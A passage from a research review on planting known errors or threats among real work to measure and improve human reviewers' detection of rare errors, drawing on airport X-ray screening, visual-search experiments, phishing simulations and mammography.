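| First half-year | 93 (16%) | 159 (25%) | 357 (52%) |
| Eighth half-year | 189 (53%) | 324 (82%) | 728 (100%) |
| Average of all eight | 125 | 214 | 481 |

At the airport's planting rate of 2.9%, a screener has to inspect about 3,200 bags to see 93 planted threats, and about 25,000 to see 728.

The number needed doubled over the four years because screeners' scores rose and became more alike. If everyone's true hit rate is close to 90%, chance adds less variation to the scores, but the real differences between people may shrink even more. In the earlier example, if the average rose to 90% and the standard deviation of true hit rates fell from 6 points to 3, the standard deviation due to chance would also be 3 points, and reliability would drop from about 0.7 to 0.5. Low reliability therefore means that hit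 rates are a poor way to rank people, though each person's rate may still be precise.

Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the screeners had become better at finding weapons or just more familiar with the images. They recommend replacing more images, starting with the easiest, when the average hit rate approaches 90%. An airport can also plant more threats or score people over a longer period, although a screener's recent decline will take longer to show up in a full-year score.

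## Laboratory tests of planted errors and other remedies

Catching a planted error prevents no harm in itself, so planting errors is worthwhile only if it helps reviewers catch more real ones, and if that gain justifies the extra false alarms and time. Laboratories can test this because the experimenter knows where every target is. People search with and without planted targets, and the experimenter compares how many of the other targets they find.

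The older experiments on vigilance are a poor guide to reviewing. Participants looked for brief signals, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, whereas a radiologist can view an image for as long as she chooses. Experiments on visual search are closer to her work.

### Bursts of common targets

In 2007 Wolfe's group reported seven experiments on ways to reduce misses of rare targets. According to Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the group had two people search together, made people answer more slowly, put several targets in one image, and added common targets in the hope that people would find more of the rare ones. Peltier and Becker report that the only remedy that worked was inserting short periods when targets were common and people received feedback.

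*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the 2016 study by Chen and Howe, describes these bursts in detail. After 300 training images, people searched 1,000 baggage X-rays at 2% prevalence without feedback. Among these, Wolfe's group inserted ten bursts of 40 images, at 50% prevalence and with feedback. People did equally well at both prevalences, without the usual rise in misses of rare targets. But they raised more false alarms, and their d′ stayed about the same. They seem to have become less cautious during the bursts and stayed that way afterwards.

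A lower criterion can still be useful, since a simple warning did not stop drivers from missing rare hazards. But the bursts added a lot of work, with 400 images on top of the original 1,000, and they used 200 planted targets to help people find 20 rare ones.

Chen and Howe report a second, partial success from the 2007 experiments. People found more examples of a rare tool when another tool appeared often, but a water bottle that appeared in 44% of images did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1%. This was an early sign that planted errors have to resemble the real ones.

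The effect of a burst also fades within a few dozen images, according to Chen and Howe. An employer would therefore have to repeat the bursts often or scatter the planted errors through the work.

Two later studies tried bursts on professionals, one with cytologists and the other with newly trained US airport officers. The airport study, *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013), tested 125 officers. According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, they searched five sets of X-rayed bags for guns, knives and bombs. Threats were rare in the first three sets, common in the fourth and rare again in the fifth. The officers detected threats better in the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth.

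Chen and Howe report that in both studies the professionals became less cautious but also better at telling targets from harmless objects, which is a more attractive result than the one from 2007. But the officers all saw the sets in the same order, so they had practised on four sets before they reached the fifth, and people who have just finished training are probably still improving.

Practice is a good explanation for the rise in d′ but a worse one for the change in criterion, because there is no obvious reason why practice should make someone report threats more readily. So the burst probably lowered the officers' criterion, but it may not have improved their ability to recognise a threat. A second group of officers who saw five sets with few threats would have shown how much of the improvement came from practice.

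### Planted targets scattered through the work

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker and colleagues, January 2026) is the most direct laboratory test of planted errors. In the first of its four experiments, 102 students searched displays of 12 shapes for a T among Ls. In a control block, each student searched 250 displays, 25 of which contained a T, and received no feedback. In another block, they searched the same mix plus 50 extra displays with feedback. After answering each extra display, they saw a message for three seconds showing whether a T was present, with any T circled in red.

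About half the students received the 50 extra displays in a burst in the middle of the block, and half of those displays contained a T. For the other students, the extra displays came at random points and all contained a T. Both arrangements raised the hit rate on the 25 unplanted Ts, and the gains did not differ significantly. False-alarm rates stayed below 2.2% throughout. With planting, students spent an average of 3.0 seconds on displays without a T, instead of 2.8. The planting itself took more time than this slowdown, because it added a fifth more displays and two and a half minutes of feedback.

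Becker and colleagues used scattered targets in the other three experiments, partly because these interrupt the work only briefly.

#### Targets that nobody planted

In the second experiment, 160 students looked for either a T or an O. Half the shapes in a clean display were Ls, which resemble Ts, and the other half were Qs, which resemble Os. Each target appeared in 15 of 150 ordinary displays. Becker and colleagues then added 50 planted targets and varied how many were Ts and how many were Os.

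The table shows the gain in hit rate on each unplanted target. Becker and colleagues divided the average gain by the standard deviation of gains among students, so a value of 0.5 means the average gain was half a standard deviation.

| Share of the 50 planted targets that were of this kind | Share of all displays containing this kind | Gain in hit rate on unplanted targets of this kind |
|---|---|---|
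| None | 7.5% | −0.16 (not significant) |
| 20% | 12.5% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 20% | 0.70 |
| 80% | 27.5% | 0.60 |
| 100% | 32.5% | 0.82 |

Students who saw 50 planted Ts became better at finding Ts and no better at finding Os. The more often a target appeared among the planted ones, the more its detection tended to improve. (The value for 50% is probably too high relative to the others. Becker and colleagues averaged over both targets in that group, which makes each student's score less noisy and so reduces the spread.)

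Planting only some types of target also makes the others a smaller share of what the reviewer sees. Os appeared in 10% of displays in the control block but in only 7.5% once the 50 planted Ts were added. Detection of Os did not fall significantly, but their smaller share is a reason to watch for harm when an employer plants only the errors that are easiest to make.

A planted error doesn't have to match the real one exactly, though. In the 2007 bursts, the guns and knives that people saw with feedback were different from the ones they had to find without it, and the bursts still helped. Ts and Os look very different, whereas most weapons share some features. Becker and colleagues suggest that a varied set of planted guns, knives and bombs might help people find weapons in general, but nobody has tested this in their task.

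#### Where people looked

The third experiment repeated the second with an eye tracker and 24 shapes in each display. Becker and colleagues planted one target in 80% of the extra displays and the other in 20%. The hit rate of the 32 students on unplanted targets, averaged over both kinds, rose from 68.0% to 75.6%.

About 70% of this gain came from targets that students would otherwise never have looked at directly. They missed 17.8% of targets without looking directly at them in the control block, and 12.5% with planting. The share of targets that they looked at but failed to report did not change significantly.

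Planting targets did not make students search more thoroughly. Before declaring a display empty, they looked at 16.8 of the 24 shapes with planting and 16.5 without, and took about the same time. But with planting, they looked more often in their first 12 or so glances at shapes that resembled the target Becker and colleagues had planted most, such as Qs when most planted targets were Os.

Psychologists call this guidance. It explains why the benefit didn't spread to a target nobody had planted. People who look at round shapes first gain little when the target is a T. Becker and colleagues don't rule out that planting also makes people search for longer, since it did in their other experiments. Watching the students' eyes may have made them unusually careful in both blocks and hidden any difference in search time.

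The evidence for guidance is stronger than the evidence that planting helped students more with the frequently planted target than with the other target. Students found more of the frequently planted target than the other in the planted block, but by chance they had also found slightly more of it in the control block. The difference between the gains for the two targets was not significant in this experiment, though it was in the fourth.

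#### Whether feedback helps

In the last experiment, 81 students did the 80/20 version of the task. About half received feedback on the planted targets. For the rest, planted displays looked the same as unplanted ones. Averaged over both groups, the hit rate on unplanted targets was 68.7% without planting and 74.4% with it. The rate rose from 70.5% to 78.9% for the frequently planted target and from 66.9% to 69.9% for the other, but the second increase was not significant.

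The gain from planting did not differ significantly between students with and without feedback (p = 0.38). Meeting more targets was enough to produce a gain, so planting works at least partly by raising their prevalence. A reviewer could therefore benefit even if nobody told her which errors were planted.

Students in the feedback group did find more targets overall, 75.1% against 68.0%, and Becker and colleagues take this as a sign that feedback helps. But these averages include the control block, in which neither group received feedback. The feedback group may have contained better searchers. Students who did the planted block first may also have carried a benefit from feedback into the control block.

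Becker and colleagues also report that detection of the rarely planted target improved significantly only in the group with feedback. The p-value of 0.042 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.08. A significant gain in only one group is also weak evidence that the groups differ. The separate contribution of feedback therefore remains unproven.

There are still reasons to give feedback on planted targets. Without it, students missed about 30% of them, and a target they never notice can't make targets seem more common to them. When these students did get feedback, it was only on displays that contained a target, so it should avoid the greater caution that Caruso and colleagues linked to feedback on every item.

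#### Sensitivity or caution

In all four experiments, people found more targets without raising significantly more false alarms. Becker and colleagues suggest that planting, unlike the 2007 bursts, improved sensitivity. Their finding that people looked in better places first supports this, because such guidance should help people find targets without making them flag more clean displays.

The false alarms are less informative because there were so few. Suppose students in the fourth experiment had a false-alarm rate of 1% and only lowered their criterion. Raising their hit rate from 68.7% to 74.4% would then have raised their false-alarm rate to about 1.6%. With 120 clean displays per block, that is less than one extra false alarm per student, which an experiment could easily miss. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that there were too few false alarms to calculate d′ and c in the usual way.

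An increase this small could still matter at work. If 10 of 10,000 items contain real errors, the same change would mean that reviewers catch about half an extra error on average and raise more than 50 extra false alarms.

#### The gap to real error rates

Targets in these experiments were far more common than errors in much real work. In the first experiment, unplanted Ts appeared in 10% of displays, and planting brought the total to 25%. In the others, 20% of ordinary displays contained a T or an O, and planting raised the share to 40%. If an employer with 10 real errors in 10,000 items wanted 25% of items to contain errors, it would have to add about 3,300 items with planted errors. Airports plant threats in only 1% to 4% of bags.

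The benefit could be smaller or larger at such low rates. Planting errors at 3% would give the reviewer fewer targets to learn from than these students had. But it would make errors about 30 times as common when the real rate is 0.1%, whereas Becker and colleagues made targets only two to two and a half times as common. If detection rises with the logarithm of frequency, as it did in the phone game, the larger multiple could produce a larger gain. The students also searched for simple shapes for only a few minutes at a time, so the experiments are weak evidence about the effect of months of planted errors.

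### Planted errors against a second reader

An employer trying to improve reviewing could pay for planted errors or for a second reviewer. Chen and Howe compared the two in a simulation of breast screening. At Breast Screen Victoria in Australia, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and a third decides when they disagree. Chen and Howe tested whether one reader with planted targets, which they call catch trials, could do better for the same amount of work.

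Chen and Howe's observers were mostly students. In the first experiment, they looked for a faint, rotated T on a noisy background. A T appeared in 4% of images, and a similar-looking L, which stood for a harmless lump, appeared in another 4%. Under double screening, both observers in each of seven pairs searched the same set of images, and a reviewer settled their disagreements. Under the catch-trial method, only one observer searched each image, which left time for many extra images, all containing a T. These catch trials raised the share of images with a T to 44%, so there must have been roughly 70 of them for every 100 ordinary images. Observers received feedback only on the catch trials. They also knew why the catch trials were there, because Chen and Howe thought a clinic could not deceive its radiologists.

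Two reviewers then checked the images that the single observer had flagged. The second looked only at images that the first had rejected, and an image counted as flagged if either reviewer agreed with the observer.

The second experiment differed only in its target, a disc with a fuzzy edge that looked more like a real tumour and was easy to confuse with the background. To compare the methods, Chen and Howe repeatedly drew new samples from their data and counted how often each measure was higher with catch trials. They report the results as odds, which the table converts to percentages.

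| Measure | Higher with catch trials, letters | Higher with catch trials, fuzzy discs |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 90% of samples | 90% of samples |
| False-alarm rate | 86% | Over 99.9% |
| d′ | 76% | 46% |

A value near 50% means that neither method did better. Catch trials therefore probably raised the hit rate in both experiments, but the evidence that they improved sensitivity was weak for letters and absent for discs. With discs, the false-alarm rate almost tripled to about 20%. Chen and Howe judged this too high for a screening service and did not recommend a clinical trial.

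Catch trials also slowed observers in the letter experiment, where they took 22.8 seconds to declare an image clean, compared with 13.5 seconds without catch trials. There was no such difference with discs.

The experiment was a demanding test of planting because its design gave double screening an advantage on hits. Suppose every observer and reviewer independently catches 70% of targets. Double screening would then catch 78%, because a target counts if any two of the three people see it. The catch-trial method would catch only 64%, because nobody else looks at an image that the single observer has passed. By the same reasoning, the catch-trial method should also produce fewer false alarms. In the experiment, it probably produced more hits and more false alarms than double screening, which suggests that the catch trials made observers much more willing to flag images.

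Chen and Howe did not test a reader working alone without catch trials, so their results don't show how much planting errors would help an employer who can't afford a second reader. With only 13 observers using both methods, the experiments could also have missed a moderate difference in sensitivity.

How easy the targets were to recognise probably explains much of the disagreement between these studies. Letters on a plain background produced few extra false alarms, while X-rayed baggage and fuzzy discs produced many. Signal detection theory predicts this even if planting does nothing except lower the criterion:

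| Reviewer | Hit rate before and after | False-alarm rate before and after |
|---|---|---|
| d′ of 2, errors hard to recognise | 69% and 84% | 6.7% and 16% |
| d′ of 4, errors easy to recognise | 69% and 84% | 0.02% and 0.13% |

Both reviewers lower their cut-off by half a standard deviation and catch 15 more errors in every 100. The first also raises more than 900 extra false alarms per 10,000 correct items, compared with about 11 for the second. Planting errors should therefore add the fewest false alarms when a reviewer would recognise the errors at once if she looked properly, such as a date that can't exist. For errors that need a difficult judgement, planting may mostly make her flag more correct work.

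### False feedback and appeals to effort

An alternative to planting errors is to use false feedback to make errors seem more common. In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Schwark and colleagues had people search displays for letters. When people correctly said a display had no target, the researchers falsely told them 20% of the time that they had missed one. If 1% of items contained errors, feedback like this would make it look as though about 21% did. People missed fewer targets and raised more false alarms. They also earned points for right answers and lost them for wrong ones, so the false feedback may not have been the only cause.

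Kunar and colleagues tested false feedback without rewards. Sixty people without medical training each searched 500 mammograms, 20 of which had a cancer superimposed on them. One group received no feedback. After each of the first four blocks, the other two groups read a message saying that most people miss 20% of cancers and giving a made-up rate for their own misses. This rate averaged 16.5% for one group and 40% for the other.

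Compared with the group without feedback, people who thought they were doing badly missed fewer cancers, raised more false alarms and spent longer on clean images. Their criterion shifted, but their d′ did not change significantly. They also reported putting in the least effort of any group, despite their longer searches. Telling people they were doing well had no detectable effect.

Kunar and colleagues then tried to remove the extra false alarms by also telling people that they were raising too many. People still raised more false alarms than a group without feedback, and they no longer missed significantly fewer cancers. With 20 people in each group, the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest reduction in misses.

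False feedback takes almost no work, since nobody has to make or review planted errors. But it works only while people believe it, and a reviewer who discovers that her employer invented her results has good reason to distrust later ones. It also can't measure how well she catches errors. With planted errors, an employer can truthfully tell her that she missed something and show her what it was.

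Honest appeals to effort have had mixed results. In the same paper, people who signed a pledge to do their best missed fewer Ts in a letter search and had a higher d′, but the pledge made no difference when people searched mammograms. Reading a passage about the dangers of misdiagnosis did reduce missed cancers, with no significant rise in false alarms. Each experiment lasted a single session, and the effect of a pledge may fade within days.

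Unequal rewards can also help. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed across targets than when every target earned the same. Prevalence had a stronger influence than reward when the two conflicted.

### Slower searches

People may miss rare targets because they stop searching too early, so Wolfe's group tried to slow them down with the "speeding tickets" mentioned earlier. *Errors in Low Prevalence Visual Search*, the group's conference abstract, describes a search for guns and knives in X-rayed bags. People missed 18% of targets at 50% prevalence and 40% at 1–2% prevalence. A warning appeared whenever someone began to declare bags empty too quickly. The warnings added about 0.7 seconds to each such answer, but accuracy did not improve.

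Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, suggest that people had stopped searching and were just waiting to answer. The researchers tried to make the extra time more useful by showing people which parts of an image they had already searched. Students looked for the cartoon character Waldo in crowded scenes, or for a T among Ls, and the target was present in 10% of the images. The computer either uncovered each part of a dim image when the student looked at it or dimmed each part after the student had looked at it. In one experiment without an eye tracker, the computer uncovered the parts automatically in reading order.

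| Search and method | Hit rate, without and with | False-alarm rate, without and with |
|---|---|---|
| Waldo, uncover when looked at | 65% and 76% | 15% and 12% |
| Waldo, dim afterwards | 66% and 53% | 9% and 10% |
| Waldo, uncover automatically | 71% and 59% | 22% and 27% |
| Letters, dim afterwards | 35% and 32% | 2% and 3% |
| Letters, uncover when looked at | 35% and 37% | 2% and 6% |

The first version looked promising, but the same method didn't help with letters, and two of the other versions made people perform worse. When the computer dimmed areas that students had already seen, they returned to those areas less often. In a crowded scene, they could easily have looked at one figure, overlooked Waldo next to it and never returned to that area.

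A checklist that marks each page of a contract as "read" could have the same drawback. The reviewer can see that she has covered every page, but she may have checked only one of the figures on a page.

### Second readers and forced choices

Having two people check each item should reduce misses if they miss different things. Two reviewers who each miss 31% of errors and flag 6.7% of correct items would together miss about 10% of errors and flag 13% of correct items, if their mistakes are independent and a flag from either one counts. A single reviewer with the same sensitivity could also cut her misses to 10% by lowering her criterion for flagging, but she would then flag about 24% of correct items. Adding a second reviewer therefore achieves the same reduction in misses with fewer false flags, though it doubles the cost.

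A second reviewer adds nothing if both reviewers miss the same errors. Evidence is mixed on whether a second searcher helps find rare targets. Chen and Howe say that when Wolfe's group had two people search the same images in 2007, the pair did no better than its better member, because both people tended to miss the same targets. Kunar and colleagues cite the same experiments, along with their own work, as evidence that double reading reduces the tendency to miss rare targets. Both could be right if a pair does better than the average searcher but no better than its better member.

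*Errors in visual search* found that misses of clearly visible targets were almost entirely random, so someone who misses such a target once may well find it next time. People were more likely to miss the same targets repeatedly when these were hard to see. The same pattern probably holds between two people, so a second reviewer should help most with errors that are plain once someone looks at them. A faint tumour that one radiologist can't distinguish from healthy tissue may be just as hard for her colleague to distinguish.

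In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, Taylor and colleagues changed the question instead. They asked people to pick out the item most similar to the target in every display, whether or not a target was present. They found no low-prevalence effect with this question in any of three experiments with about 40 people each, but a strong one in people given normal instructions.

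This "similarity search" removes two of the usual reasons for missing rare targets, because the searcher can't stop early and answer "nothing here" and doesn't have to decide how much evidence is enough. But she also picks something in displays that contain no target. If she did this with 10,000 documents, she would produce 10,000 suspicious passages, and someone would still have to decide which ones were wrong.

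Gillies and Kosovicheva added a yes-or-no decision. According to Becker and colleagues, people first chose the item most similar to the target and then said whether it was a target. The low-prevalence effect returned in the second answer. Making people find the best candidate therefore does not stop them from rejecting it when they expect it to be harmless.

Since all these remedies have drawbacks or fail, Peltier and Becker propose choosing reviewers who are already good at finding rare targets. They tested 141 students on a letter search at 50% and at 10% prevalence, and on memory, attention and personality. Students who did well at 50% also tended to do well at 10%, with a correlation of 0.67, so performance on common targets accounted for about 45% of the variation in performance on rare ones. Adding visual memory, vigilance, attentional control and introversion raised this to just over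 half.

After some practice, the test at 50% prevalence took only 54 searches. An employer could give applicants a similar test with planted errors, provided that the errors resembled those they would have to find on the job. Peltier and Becker used the same kind of display in both search tasks, so the correlation between scores on a short test and performance in a job with more varied errors would probably be lower.

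## Planted errors in live work

Airports have planted threats in passengers' bags for more than two decades, but there is much more evidence on how well screeners find these planted threats than on how well they find real weapons.

### Scores and real detection at airports

At the European airport that Buser and colleagues studied, the average hit rate on planted threats rose to about 90%, perhaps only because screeners had come to know the images. New staff could also account for part of the rise, since the number of screeners grew from 403 to 497 over the four years. Covert tests with real prohibited items could have shown whether real detection rose too, but Buser and colleagues give only their average over the whole period, 79%.

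Researchers sometimes treat the benefit of threat image projection (TIP) as established. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, write that it improves threat detection, and one of the works they cite for its benefits is a 2005 study by Hofer and Schwaninger. That study measured how consistent screeners' scores were, not whether TIP improves detection. QinetiQ, the company that manages the British image library, lists "enhanced motivation and vigilance" among the benefits of TIP, but gives no detection rates to support this. It also produces a monthly summary of TIP results from UK airports for the regulators. The summaries would show how scores on planted threats have changed, but not how many real weapons got through.

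Becker and colleagues are more careful, describing TIP as mainly a tool for training and monitoring. They cite an analysis by Cutler and Paddock to suggest that it might also directly help screeners detect rare threats. Their laboratory results make this more plausible, since planted targets helped students find others of the same kind, but they did not test it at an airport.

US airports stopped using TIP after the attacks of September 2001 because officials feared that it would cause delays. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the new federal agency that had taken over screening, brought TIP back in 2003 with a library that grew from about 200 images to more than 2,000. The pause and return came close to being a natural experiment, but airports also had new staff and new procedures in those years, and fear of terrorism was much greater, so even a clear change in detection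 would be hard to attribute to planted threats.

The public results of covert tests don't settle whether TIP helps either. Press reports in 2004, after TIP had returned, suggested that screeners were failing about as often as in 1987, when they missed about 20% of hidden items. The TSA replied that the newer tests were not comparable. It makes its tests harder once screeners learn to pass them, so the failure rate could stay constant even if screeners improved. Some tests also involve items hidden on a person's body, which practice with X-ray images wouldn't help a screener find. The TSA treats the detailed results as security-sensitive, so outside researchers can't separate these cases.

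### What the covert tests do establish

Buser and colleagues found that screeners with higher TIP scores passed more covert tests. They report that an earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues found a correlation of 0.31 between the two measures in one set of data and none in another.

A correlation like this supports using TIP to identify weak screeners. It doesn't show whether TIP makes screeners better, because a screener with sharp eyes and good knowledge of weapons would do well on both measures even if planting had no effect on her. To find out whether planting helps, researchers would have to compare screeners who see planted threats with similar screeners who see fewer or none.

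Buser and colleagues' statistical model also gives a rough idea of how much better screeners with good TIP scores do in covert tests. The airport's quality-control team rated the difficulty of each test on three levels. The table shows the chance, calculated from the model's coefficients, that a screener finds a hidden gun at one checkpoint with one type of X-ray machine.

| Difficulty of the covert test | TIP score one standard deviation below average | Average TIP score | One standard deviation above |
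|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 76% | 82% | 87% |
| Middle | 51% | 61% | 69% |
| Highest | 27% | 35% | 44% |

A screener with a very good TIP score would still miss more than half of the guns in the hardest tests. How well a gun is hidden matters much more than whether the screener is average or good.

The effect of difficulty may be somewhat exaggerated, though. The quality-control team reviewed the X-ray image and rated the difficulty again after each test, when it already knew whether the screener had found the item. The team might have judged a gun to be well hidden because the screener had missed it.

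### How real the planted threats look

The images that TIP software produces don't always look realistic. In *Examining Threat Image Projection Artifacts and Related Issues* (2018), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger asked screeners to rate such images, and the screeners judged 80% of them realistic. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), by the same researchers, reports further results from that study and puts the share of unrealistic images at 34%. The two figures come from different questions about the same images, so the difference doesn't show that TIP got worse.

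The researchers first interviewed nine screeners. Five said the software sometimes positioned threats badly. All nine said that nothing outside the image, such as a short delay or a noise from the computer, revealed that a threat was planted.

In the main study, 51 other screeners rated 600 images from 14 X-ray machines at a European airport. At least 12 screeners rated each image on a seven-point scale, and the researchers counted an artefact as present if the average rating, rounded to a whole number, was five or more. They had included extra images of threats that screeners had missed at work, and corrected the percentages for this.

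There were two common artefacts:

- In 17% of images, the threat was in a physically implausible place. A bomb might appear to pass through the solid heel of a shoe.
- In 15%, the threat was badly aligned with the things around it. A laptop, watch and belt might all lie square to the tray while a bomb lay at an angle.

At least one of these artefacts appeared in 24% of images. Screeners also thought that 26% showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would put it. The 34% is the share with an artefact, an unrealistic scenario or both.

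Most of the trouble came from trays of loose items such as shoes, jackets and keys. When the software added a threat to a tray, screeners found an artefact or an unrealistic scenario in 65% of the images, compared with only 8% when it added one to a bag or suitcase. In an X-ray of a full bag, objects overlap and the viewer often can't tell which is in front, so a weapon could plausibly lie almost anywhere. An implausibly placed weapon is much easier to notice in a tray that holds only a shoe.

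These percentages probably overstate how often screeners notice artefacts on the job. The raters had an hour of instruction on artefacts and could press a button to outline the planted threat in red. When first asked whether an image looked artificial in general, they said yes for only 14% of images. On the other hand, few screeners have seen a real bomb in an X-ray image, so they may not know when a planted one looks wrong. An artefact could also draw a screener's eye without her realising it, which ratings would not reveal.

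### How a badly fitted threat inflates the score

In their 2025 study, Riz à Porta and colleagues tested whether artefacts make planted threats easier to find. They had 83 screeners who had not taken part in the rating study inspect the same 600 X-ray images, a quarter of which contained a threat. Each screener took between an hour and an hour and a half. Screeners had to double-click on anything suspicious before rejecting an image, so correctly guessing that a bag contained a threat was not enough.

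The researchers then used path analysis, a set of linked regressions that requires them to assume which characteristics of an image influence which others. The table gives the direct effect of each characteristic on the share of screeners who missed the threat. The effects are in standard deviations, so 0.50 means a one-standard-deviation increase in the characteristic raises the miss rate by half a standard deviation.

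| Characteristic of the image | Effect on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| Threat seen from a difficult angle | 0.50 |
| Other items overlapping the threat | 0.30 |
| Threat badly aligned with other items | −0.16 |
| Threat in an implausible place | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Cluttered or opaque bag | −0.02 (not significant) |

Bad alignment made threats easier to find, but implausible placement had no detectable effect. Riz à Porta and colleagues explain this by the order in which people process an image. People register orientation before they recognise any objects, so one tilted shape among straight ones stands out immediately. To notice that a bomb passes through the heel of a shoe, a screener first has to see the bomb and the shoe as separate things, and by then she has probably found the bomb.

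Clutter made threats harder to find only indirectly, because a fuller bag has more items that can overlap the threat.

Alignment artefacts have only a small effect on the airport's overall miss rate. Images with an alignment artefact scored about 2.17 points higher on the seven-point scale than images without one, and each point reduced the miss rate by about 3 percentage points, so an artefact lowered the miss rate by about 6.5 percentage points. About one image in six had this artefact, so removing every such artefact would raise the airport's miss rate by about 1.1 percentage points, from 11.7% to 12.8%. Based on the confidence interval for the effect of alignment, the increase would be roughly 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points.

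This calculation leaves out slight misalignment, which also lowers the miss rate in the researchers' model. The average image had an alignment rating of about 3. If every image had scored 1, the model would predict a miss rate about 6 points higher, or roughly 18%. That overstates the distortion, because real weapons don't always lie straight in bags either, but the true distortion could well be larger than 1.1 points.

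Easy bags appear to inflate the detection rate more than artefacts do. When Riz à Porta and colleagues left out images of simple bags and trays, the rate fell by about 10 percentage points. A terrorist would presumably choose a cluttered bag, so a rate of about 78% may be a better guide to the detection of real threats than the recorded 88%. The lower figure is close to the 79% in the covert tests that Buser and colleagues analysed, though the agreement may be a coincidence.

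A rough calculation also suggests that recognising fakes can't explain the whole gap between planted and real threats. Suppose a reviewer recognises a share r of the planted errors as fakes and always flags those, and that her hit rate on the others is h. Her recorded hit rate will be

recorded hit rate = r + (1 − r) × h

If h is 79% and a screener recognises one planted threat in six as artificial, her logged detection rate will be 82.5%. To reach 90%, she would have to recognise just over half. Screeners rated far fewer images than that as artificial, so differences in difficulty probably account for much of the gap.

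Planted threats could do harm besides inflating scores. In the eye-tracking experiment by Becker and colleagues, people learned to look first at shapes that resembled the planted targets. If planted threats tend to be crooked, screeners could learn to look for crooked objects, which would do little to help them find a carefully packed bomb. Riz à Porta and colleagues doubt that this happens much, because a screener who relied only on bad alignment would find about one planted threat in six, whereas screeners at the airport found 88%. The gap shows that screeners weren't relying only on such artefacts, but they could still have looked at crooked objects first and searched the rest of the bag less carefully.

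The researchers propose planting more threats in bags of at least medium complexity, where only 6% of images had artefacts. The 2022 paper adds that some threats should still go into trays, because screeners might otherwise stop paying attention to trays. Similarly, if an employer planted errors only in a document's dense tables, where they blend in best, reviewers could learn to skim the plain paragraphs.

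### Simulated phishing

Many employers plant simulated phishing e-mails among their staff's ordinary mail. An employee who clicks the link in one sees a page that identifies the e-mail as a test and lists the signs she missed. Like TIP, this combines a planted error with immediate feedback.

Rarity also seems to make malicious e-mails harder to detect. *A Survey on Human and Personality Vulnerability Assessment in Cyber-security* (2021) describes an experiment in which Sawyer and Hancock made 1%, 5% or 20% of e-mails suspicious. People detected the attacks less accurately at 1%. The survey connects this with automatic filters, which stop most attacks before anyone sees them, so people have little experience of the few that get through. The experiment is one of the few on rare errors in which people judged messages instead of searching pictures.

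Simulated e-mails would have to be very frequent to change prevalence much. Suppose an employee receives 2,000 e-mails a month, two of which are real attacks.

| Simulated attacks per month | Share of all e-mails that are attacks, real or simulated |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.15% |
| 18 | 1% |
| 103 | 5% |

Even with a monthly test, attacks remain extremely rare. If the test helps, it probably does so mainly by teaching people what an attack looks like or reminding them that attacks exist. To match the rates at which planted targets have worked in the laboratory, an employer would have to send several simulated attacks every working day, and staff would probably start to report a lot of genuine mail.

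The feedback is also less complete than at an airport. A screener has to decide about every bag, but an employee can ignore an e-mail. Suppose 1,000 employees receive a simulated attack, 600 open it, 60 click on the link and 90 report it. The employer might announce that only 6% of staff were fooled, but the total includes 400 people who never opened the e-mail. Another 450 opened it and did nothing, perhaps because they recognised it or perhaps because they were busy. The hit rate among those who opened it could therefore be anywhere from 15%, if only those who reported it recognised it, to 90%, if everyone who didn't click recognised it.

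The click rate also depends on how convincing the e-mail is. An employer who sends a clever fake in January and a crude one in December will see fewer clicks in December even if nobody has learned anything. Sending each version to a random half of the staff in both months would solve this problem, but the result would still measure only how staff respond to simulated attacks. To learn about real attacks, the employer would have to compare how often trained and untrained staff fall for e-mails that outsiders sent.

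### Forensic cases, data labels and mammograms

A forensic laboratory can plant a whole case, as the Houston Forensic Science Center does by submitting made-up cases to its examiners alongside real ones. Because the case arrives through the normal channels, it tests everything from the paperwork to the final report, whereas TIP tests only the few seconds in which a screener looks at an image. A case also takes much more work to prepare, so a laboratory will have far fewer of them from which to estimate each examiner's hit rate.

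Examiners may recognise some planted cases. A laboratory can measure this by asking them to record whether they suspect a case is planted before they learn the answer. It should then calculate the hit rate separately for planted cases that nobody suspected. It also needs to know how often examiners suspect real cases, because an examiner who thinks every third case is a test will flag a third of the planted ones by chance.

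Companies that pay people online to label data mix in items with known answers, called gold questions. A worker who gets one wrong may see a correction or lose access to the job, so workers have a strong reason to adapt to the gold questions, including to how often each answer is the correct one.

Signal detection theory predicts what happens if this mix differs from the mix in the real work. Suppose 10% of the real posts are offensive, and a worker looking for them has a d′ of 2 and treats misses and false alarms as equally bad.

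| Share of gold questions that are offensive | Offensive posts caught per 1,000 real posts | Harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46 of 100 | 16 of 900 |
| 50% | 84 of 100 | 143 of 900 |

The table assumes that she sets her criterion entirely by the gold questions, which is an extreme case, since she also sees the real posts. With a balanced mix, she would catch many more offensive posts but raise about nine times as many false alarms. Whether that is a distortion or an improvement depends on what the company does with the flags. If a second person checks them all, the company may want the balanced mix.

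In medicine, the nearest equivalent to TIP would be to insert fictional patients into a radiologist's work. The team at the breast-screening clinic described earlier did this to measure detection, but planted too few cancers to raise prevalence much.

Raising prevalence from 0.3% to the 3% typical of TIP would require about 280 planted cancers for every 10,000 women. At the reading speeds recorded in England, 55 to 74 seconds per woman, the planted cases would add only four to six hours to the 150 to 200 hours needed for the real mammograms. Preparing 280 believable patients would take longer, and the clinic would need a reliable way to remove each one before anybody booked an appointment or filed a record.

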